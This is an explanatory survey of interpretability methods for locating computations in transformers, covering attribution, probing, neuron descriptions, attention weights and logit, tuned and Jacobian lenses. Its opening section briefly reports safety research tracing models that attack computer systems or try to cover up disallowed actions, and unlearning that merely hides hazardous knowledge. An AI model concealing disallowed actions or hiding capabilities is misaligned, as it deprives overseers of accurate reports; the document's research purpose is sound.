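# Locating computation in transformers: observation, attribution, probing and intervention compared

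## What it means to locate a computation in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes a piece of text and scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. The steps in between are determined by numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those steps do. Localisation is the part of that field that looks for which pieces of the network a model uses to recall a fact, complete a sentence or refuse a request.

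Much of the demand for locating computations now comes from safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic has turned towards tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, including models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up disallowed actions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers added a statement of harmful intent to 129 two-choice questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. They traced the wrong answers to a single internal feature connected with refusal, and suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%. Researchers can also use localisation to check whether another method worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most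 of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### The forward pass

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in the terms most later work uses. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus whatever earlier components have added at that position.

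Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head at position *i* gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, with the weights summing to one, and adds up what it finds there:

head output at *i* = Σⱼ (weight on *j*) × (vector at *j*) × (the head's output-value matrix)

The output-value matrix determines what an attention head copies. A separate pair of matrices, the query and key matrices, determines which positions it copies from, so researchers can study these two parts of the head's computation separately.

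Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which comes after the heads and works on one position at a time. Each neuron in the block multiplies the residual stream by its own input weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

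At the end the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out:

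logits = (starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

One can therefore calculate how much each component adds to the score of a particular word. But the model rescales the residual stream before the final multiplication, by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the score is a sum of separate contributions only if one holds that factor fixed.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates using neurons as the smallest unit in which to locate a computation. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the standard remedy, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite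 an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a much larger dictionary. Researchers then study those features instead of neurons. However, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are.

### Mary and John

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). It became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads that accounts for most of GPT-2 small's performance on it. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task is convenient because the right answer is one token and the rule is simple: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

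The starting vector at the last position, "to", contains nothing about Mary, and MLP blocks cannot read from other positions. At least one attention head must therefore move the name, or something that identifies it, to the end of the prompt.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this type, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. Softmax works with exponentials, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A component that makes names in general more likely raises both scores without changing the difference, so the measure suits the question of how the model chooses between the two. But it doesn't account for other words. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure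 Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because another word sometimes scores higher than both names.

Most experiments also need a second input to compare with the original prompt, which is called the clean input. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a counterfactual input, in which Mary gives the apple and the answer becomes "John". The sentence keeps its length and grammar, and any activation that differs between the two runs must depend on who is giving. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave an apple to". That version has no single right answer, and no name occurs twice.

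The choice of counterfactual determines which part of the computation one is trying to locate. If changing one name still leaves some name occurring twice, a component that only detects repetition, regardless of which name repeats, can have the same activation in both runs and be missed. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition, so the component's activation changes and it can be detected.

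### Five meanings of "where"

People who ask where a model "does" the Mary and John task may be asking several different questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another.

Researchers trying to locate a computation may want to know where the information is present. Suppose an early head detects that "John" has occurred before and writes this into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays there unless a later component deletes it. A classifier trained to detect the repetition could then succeed at that layer and at many layers after it. This would show that the information can be decoded at those layers, but not whether any later component uses it.

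Sensitivity, unlike contribution, is how much the logit difference would change if an activation changed slightly. It is measured by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. A neuron whose activation is zero on this prompt contributes nothing, but it can have a steep gradient if its output vector points towards "Mary". Conversely, a head that already puts nearly all its attention weight on "Mary" may contribute a great deal, even though a small change to its attention scores would barely affect its output.

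A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything around it is uninformative. In a model with redundant components, a component can be sufficient without being necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical chains of components running in parallel and succeeds if either chain works. Neither chain is necessary, because the model still succeeds when one is removed, but each is sufficient, because the model succeeds with that chain alone. If the model needed both chains, each would be necessary and neither sufficient.

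GPT-2 small has backup components that can compensate when others are removed. Three of its late heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the prompt and appear to be the source of the answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. Their circuit of 26 heads comes much closer to being sufficient. It kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced every other head's output with average values.

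Researchers often test for the two properties by swapping activations between runs. Putting a component's counterfactual value into the clean run tests necessity; putting its clean value into the counterfactual run tests sufficiency. It is tempting to treat these as two routes to the same number. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they measure different quantities, and that the gap between them is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

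interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, counterfactual) − Y(counterfactual, clean) + Y(counterfactual, counterfactual)

Here Y is the output, the first entry in each bracket is the state of the component, and the second is the state of everything that bypasses it. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the interaction for one of the two parallel chains is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The chain's sufficiency score is 1, and adding the interaction gives its necessity score, 1 + (−1) = 0.

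The two tests can give very different results in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used both to rank the heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. When the counterfactual swapped the two names, the rank correlation between the tests was 0.92. With three unrelated names it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. At a correlation that low, which heads count as "most important" depends mainly on the test used.

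None of this yet identifies the weights that compute the answer. For example, swapping the whole residual stream vector at the word "to" after the last layer between the clean and counterfactual runs always swaps the answer, because the next-token scores depend only on that vector. The vector is both necessary and sufficient for the answer, but the model computed the answer before that point. An activation marks a place that information passes through, and locating the computation means finding the matrices that turned one piece of information into another.

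Researchers can sometimes find leads in the weights alone, without running the model. They multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one to see how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one writes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried a version of this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. They first found the one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. The alignment between what those neurons write and what a later component reads predicted the strength of the measured coupling fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. It did not predict whether the later component would reinforce or oppose the signal, which they needed an intervention to determine.

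### Direct and total effect

Even for one component and one prompt, there are two ways to measure how much the component matters. Its direct effect is what it adds to the output with everything else held fixed. Its total effect also includes the effects of the changes it causes in later components.

An invented model with three components illustrates the difference. Component A detects that "John" has occurred twice and writes a flag into the residual stream. The flag does not directly affect either name's score. Component B reads the flag and copies "Mary" to the end, adding 3 to the logit difference. Without the flag, B copies both names equally and adds 0. Component C reads B's output and writes back −1/3 of it, adding −1. The logit difference is therefore 0 + 3 − 1 = 2.

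Now remove each component in turn, counting an effect as the amount by which the logit difference falls.

| Component removed | Direct effect | Logit difference after removal | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags the repetition) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B (copies "Mary") | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C (opposes B) | −1 | 3 | −1 |

A has no direct effect, although the model cannot do the task without it. A and B have equal total effects. The direct effects add up to the logit difference of 2, so one can treat them as shares of it. The total effects add up to 3 because they count the same contribution twice, once for A and once for B.

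A head's direct and total effects are both easy to measure in a real model. For the direct effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) describes running the model normally, then subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the very end and adding a replacement. For the total effect, one replaces the output at the head itself and runs the later layers on the result.

Removing a component also affects whatever depends on it, so its total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. For component B it is smaller, because C stops counteracting B once B is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as this difference, calculated as the change in the output minus the change in the component's direct effect, which for B is −2 − (−3) = 1.

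The effect also occurs in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. The measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components made up for about 70% of what removing a layer took away.

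C follows the same rule before and after B's removal, so it isn't a backup that switches on when something breaks, as the term "self-repair" suggests. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair in real models works like C. They could test ten heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, and seven responded in proportion to the signal that the experimenters removed. All seven had been opposing that signal in the intact model.

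### Four families of tools

Methods for locating a computation fall into four broad families, though classifications differ and Zhang and colleagues count six types. Observation records activations as the model runs, for instance to see which inputs make a neuron fire or which words a head attends to. Attribution divides an output among inputs or components without intervening on each one, using gradients or the terms that sum to the logits. Probing trains a linear classifier on a frozen model's activations to find where a given piece of information can be decoded. Intervention changes an activation, by removing it or replacing it with its value on another prompt, and measures the effect on the output. It is the only one of the four that directly tests necessity and sufficiency.

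## Looking at neurons and attention patterns

Observation takes the least computation of the four families of methods. A single forward pass produces every neuron's activation and every head's attention weights. A researcher only has to record them and look for regularities, but it is hard to determine what those regularities mean.

### Reading a neuron from its top examples

To interpret a neuron, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token. They collect the passages where it activates most strongly, called top-activating examples, and look for what they have in common. If all of them are about the Titanic, "the Titanic" becomes the working description. The researchers then check whether this description predicts the neuron's behaviour on text they didn't use to write it.

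A neuron's description is usually tested by simulation. Another language model, now the usual choice for this job, sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system that also uses activations to improve the description, by drafting it, comparing it with the neuron's activations and revising it. On three open models, this gave higher correlations than methods that write the description in one pass.

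Language models can now describe neurons using little compute. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by an explainer model with only 8 billion parameters. On automated scores, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

A description with a high score can still be incomplete. The twenty tokens that activate a neuron most strongly in a corpus of ten billion are two in a billion, and its far more numerous weaker firings may follow another pattern. A description of what makes a neuron fire also doesn't specify what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. A neuron that fires on mentions of the Titanic might promote "sank" or suppress "arrived".

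### The BERT illusion

Top examples also depend on where the text comes from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns sentences into vectors. They used "neuron" to mean any one of the 768 coordinates of the last layer's vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence.

The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have seemed to show what the neuron detects.

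To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions in the vector space, though there was no reason to expect those directions to be meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

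The explanation is mostly geometric. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any given direction differ between datasets. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest are often neighbours and resemble each other. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding 1.6 patterns per direction on average and another 0.56.

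Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would do so in a single dataset, and almost none in all four. But lists of top sentences are a poor way to find these directions, because the sentences have so much else in common.

The study is better evidence about the method than about MLP neurons. Unlike an MLP neuron, a coordinate of BERT's final vector has no nonlinear function of its own, so there is little reason for it to be more meaningful than a random direction.

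The obvious precaution is to draw examples from many kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a corpus that combines many smaller datasets, and checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

### What an attention pattern records

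An attention pattern is the table of weights that one head assigns on one input, with a row for each position the head writes to and a column for each position it reads from. The head multiplies the residual stream at position *i* by its query matrix to get a query vector, and the stream at each position *j* by its key matrix to get a key vector. It then compares them:

score(*i*, *j*) = (query at *i* · key at *j*) / √(length of the vectors)

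weight of *i* on *j* = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / Σₖ exp(score(*i*, *k*)), summing over positions *k* up to *i*

Here "length" means the number of entries. Suppose that a head at the word "to" in the Mary and John prompt gives "Mary" a score of 4, "John" a score of 2 and "store" a score of 0, and that no other position matters. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The pattern suggests that the head is fetching something from "Mary".

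That is a reasonable inference, since only attention heads move information between positions. But the pattern leaves out the vector that each weight multiplies, the residual stream at *j* after the output-value matrix, and the size of this transformed vector can vary greatly. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the product:

contribution of *j* to the head's output = ‖weight on *j* × transformed vector at *j*‖

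If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a comma whose transformed vector has length 1, and 0.2 on "Mary", whose transformed vector has length 10, their contributions to the head's output have lengths 0.8 and 2. "Mary" therefore contributes more to the output, even though the comma has the larger weight in the attention pattern.

Real models show the same mismatch. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) summarises the earlier finding that frequent tokens often get high weights but have small vectors, so they contribute less than their weights suggest. Part of the reason may be that a head's weights must sum to one. When no token is relevant, putting the weight on a token with a tiny vector barely changes the head's output.

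Even the corrected measure can mislead, because a long vector may point in a direction that no later component reads. The column labelled "John" stands for the residual stream at that position, which by the middle layers also holds whatever earlier heads have written there. A head attending to the second "John" might be copying the name or the fact that it is a repetition, and the attention pattern would look the same in both cases.

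### "Attention is not explanation"

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before most of them worked on transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common practice of explaining a prediction by highlighting the words with the highest attention weights. Their main models were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then applied a single attention layer just before the output.

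Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In a recurrent network, the correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for sorting hockey posts from baseball posts. In a much simpler network that processes each word separately, both figures were around 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlations, because its vector for one word may already contain information about all the others.

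They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original attention fell heavily on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed that prediction by just 0.006. Many texts in every dataset had such alternative weights. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the answer and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

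Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for a separate set for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Some of the datasets were also bad tests, because the network barely depended on its attention weights and shuffling them would therefore do little. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the network to weight all words equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records.

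They then trained whole "adversarial" networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one such network kept an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different attention. But the new weights were less useful in a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, that model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial network. So the original weights contained useful information about which words matter. The medical records on anaemia were an exception, as the adversarial weights did just as well there.

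*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the adversarial method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different attention on these tasks. The original result may therefore be partly due to the two-way classification tasks, where very different mixtures of words can lead to the same single number.

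The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer, and they warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. That warning seems to apply even more to transformers. The networks in the exchange had one attention layer next to the output, whereas a transformer has attention heads in every layer, and most of a head's output passes through other components before it affects a prediction.

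### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Anthropic (2022) observed that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match clean features, and Turner, Wu and Batson still assumed this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's own estimate in October 2026 was very different. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. He did not yet understand 2% to 4%. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and he counts the two separately. Neurons in many recent models multiply two numbers computed from the residual stream, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as positive.

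He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also fired on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Other cases were measurement errors. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated extra functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

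Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on thresholds. The Titanic neuron also activates more weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines, and whether to count this as one function or three is partly subjective. The comparison with 1.7% is also hard to interpret, because both the models and the tools changed in between.

In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations matter much less than strong ones, which addresses the worry that top examples leave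 the weak ones out.

They also redefined a neuron's job in terms of its connections. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom close to the topic. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

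In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' outputs instead of their inputs. They read each neuron's fixed output vector with the J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The automated description of its inputs in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention the name.

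A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is a share of cases rather than of neurons, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented related concepts.

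The replies have mostly questioned how far the results extend. On the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The rule was to keep as few neurons per token as possible without letting the loss rise by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The other three families of ordinary, or dense, models went the same way:

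| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Each neuron could still be readable, but reading them may not be enough to explain a prediction, since nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for a single token. Explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of neurons can be small.

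inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left alone one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, and needed 12% when all of them were ranked together. Moreover, in two other mixture-of-experts models the neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

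*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply that recalls the BERT study, argues that how interpretable neurons look depends on the choice of texts, and that explanations should be judged by how well they work in situations nobody has examined before. It proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post contains no measurements, so the question remains open, but these texts matter most for safety work.

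Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher writing before the technical paper appeared, accepts that some neurons that seemed to mix several meanings have only one. He doubts that neurons will be enough, partly because a neuron's top examples can suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation, and partly because language models seem to perform more separate computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects extra features to be packed into the residual stream but not into the neurons, because packing them everywhere would create too much interference.

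On balance, the new work makes a good case that one can describe what a neuron does when it fires strongly, at least in the few models that anyone has examined closely. It is much less certain that these descriptions together explain the model's behaviour. The optimists' strongest evidence also came from removing neurons, replacing them or tracing their effects, which goes beyond observing what makes them fire.

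### From observation to hypothesis

Observation alone is most conclusive when the result is negative. If a head at "to" gives "Mary" almost no attention weight, and the vector at "Mary" is of ordinary size, then the head copied almost nothing from that position on that prompt. This follows from the arithmetic of the forward pass, so no experiment could overturn it. But the head may still have picked up the name from another position, if an earlier head had moved it there.

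A large weight or activation, however, only shows that a component wrote something. It becomes a good lead when the task requires a step of that kind, as the Mary and John prompt requires some head to carry information to the last word. It is a better lead if the pattern holds across different kinds of text and if what the component writes fits what activates it. For example, the "John" neuron would have been a poor lead for anyone who looked only at its inputs.

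Such leads can be useful before anyone has explained the mechanism. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers can then test a hypothesis by intervening. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* paired attention heads with neurons that promote a particular next word, then removed the heads. Removing a head lowered the probability of its paired neuron's word more on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had not.

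## Reading activations as predictions of the next token

The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so the matrix that turns the final layer's vector into scores for tokens can also be applied to a vector from the middle of the model. Several methods use this to read an activation as a prediction of the next token.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. One takes the residual stream vector *h* after some middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix:

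logit lens(*h*) = softmax(unembed(norm(*h*)))

Sorting the vocabulary by score shows which tokens the model would rank highest if every later layer added nothing. Repeating this at each layer shows how the prediction develops. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The next item, C, might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

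*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method assumes a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. Training doesn't enforce this, so an early layer can write "Mary" in any direction as long as some later layer converts it to the output direction. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to do the conversion, and doubtful near the beginning.

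### Two ways to correct for the change of coordinates

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a translation for each layer. It multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* and adds a fixed vector *b* before the usual last steps:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(unembed(norm(*Wh* + *b*)))

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only *W* and *b*, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This creates a new problem, because training rewards the use of anything in *h* that helps predict the model's output. Suppose a layer has computed "France" in a question about a capital city. The lens may learn to map this to "Paris", even though the model only looks up the capital in a later layer. A researcher would then place the lookup too early.

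Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get their matrix from derivatives instead. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to *h* at position *t* shifts the final residual stream at *t* and at every later position *t′*. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and the lens uses its average over prompts and positions:

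*J* = average of ∂(final vector at *t′*) / ∂(*h* at *t*), over all *t′* ≥ *t*

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(unembed(norm(*Jh*)))

Setting *J* to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues computed *J* by averaging over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, which takes one backward pass per sequence for each dimension of the residual stream. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication. Shone and Dunlap used the same matrix to translate neurons' fixed output vectors.

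*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains why derivatives should work better than training here. A trained lens estimates what the model will end up predicting in a context involving France. A derivative measures what the model would become more likely to say if the "France" part of the vector grew very slightly. The change is too small to trigger further steps such as looking up the capital. Including later positions also helps, since models often retrieve facts before they need them. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", even though that is unlikely to be the next word.

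### Direct logit attribution

A lens reads everything in the residual stream at once. To credit individual components, one can split the final logit difference into separate terms.

Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be the starting vector and the outputs of all the components at the last position. Their sum is the final vector. As Ferrando and colleagues describe, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation *σ*, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned vector *β*. If one holds *σ* at the value it took on this prompt, the result splits into a sum:

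logit difference = Σₖ (*c*ₖ · *d*) / *σ* + *β* · *u*

Here *u* is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", and *d* is *u* multiplied by the learned weights, with the mean then subtracted. Each term in the sum is one component's direct effect, except the last, which belongs to no component. An MLP block's term splits into one term per neuron.

The logit lens adds up the same terms, but only for the components that have run by the middle layer, and it uses that layer's own *σ*. It therefore misses what direct attribution misses, as a small invented model can show.

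The model's residual stream has three entries. The first favours "Mary" when positive and "John" when negative, the second is a flag, and the third is irrelevant. Normalisation divides the entries by their root mean square, and the logit difference is three times the normalised first entry. Head A detects that the most recent name is a repeat and sets the flag to 6. Head B copies the other name by adding the flag's value to the first entry.

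| Source | Vector added | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 0, 6) | 0 |
| Head A | (0, 6, 0) | 0 |
| Head B | (6, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Sum | (6, 6, 6) | 3 |

The root mean square of the final vector is 6, so the normalised vector is (1, 1, 1) and the logit difference is 3. Direct attribution assigns all of it to B. But removing A before B runs leaves the flag at 0, so B adds nothing and the logit difference falls to 0, which means A's total effect is 3.

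The example also shows why the scale has to stay fixed. Subtracting A's vector at the end and recalculating the scale would give a vector of (6, 0, 6), a root mean square of 4.90 and a logit difference of 3.67. A would then appear to count against "Mary" only because it made the vector longer.

A logit lens placed between A and B reads (0, 6, 6) and shows no preference for either name. On this prompt, raising the flag raises the score of "Mary", which a J-lens could pick up. If Mary had been giving the apple, raising the flag would have raised the score of "John" instead. In a corpus with equal numbers of both prompts, the J-lens also misses A because the two effects average to zero.

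Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive this limitation in general. For a direction *v* of length one:

length of *Jv* = average size of its effect × consistency across later positions × consistency across contexts

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1, so a direction with large effects nearly vanishes from the average if those effects differ from prompt to prompt. The average may not resemble any single prompt's Jacobian. In four open models, the J-lens's leading directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors. Because averaging favors consistent effects, the lens is better suited to finding a stable topic than to finding a signal like A's, whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence.

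### The lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out "spider" before it can answer "8". They counted how often each lens ranked the concept among its top tokens at any layer.

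In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on factual chains and word associations, but large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on word associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

One factual chain shows how both the logit lens and the tuned lens can go wrong. The J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, well before the steps that led to it.

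The tuned lens did even worse in the first third of the model. Its matrix there was nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came almost entirely from *b*, which is the same for every input and so supplies a good default guess without using the activation.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are scored on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens then predicts best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a beginner's experiment, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its main score was the rank of the model's own next token, so the result largely agrees with Anthropic's.

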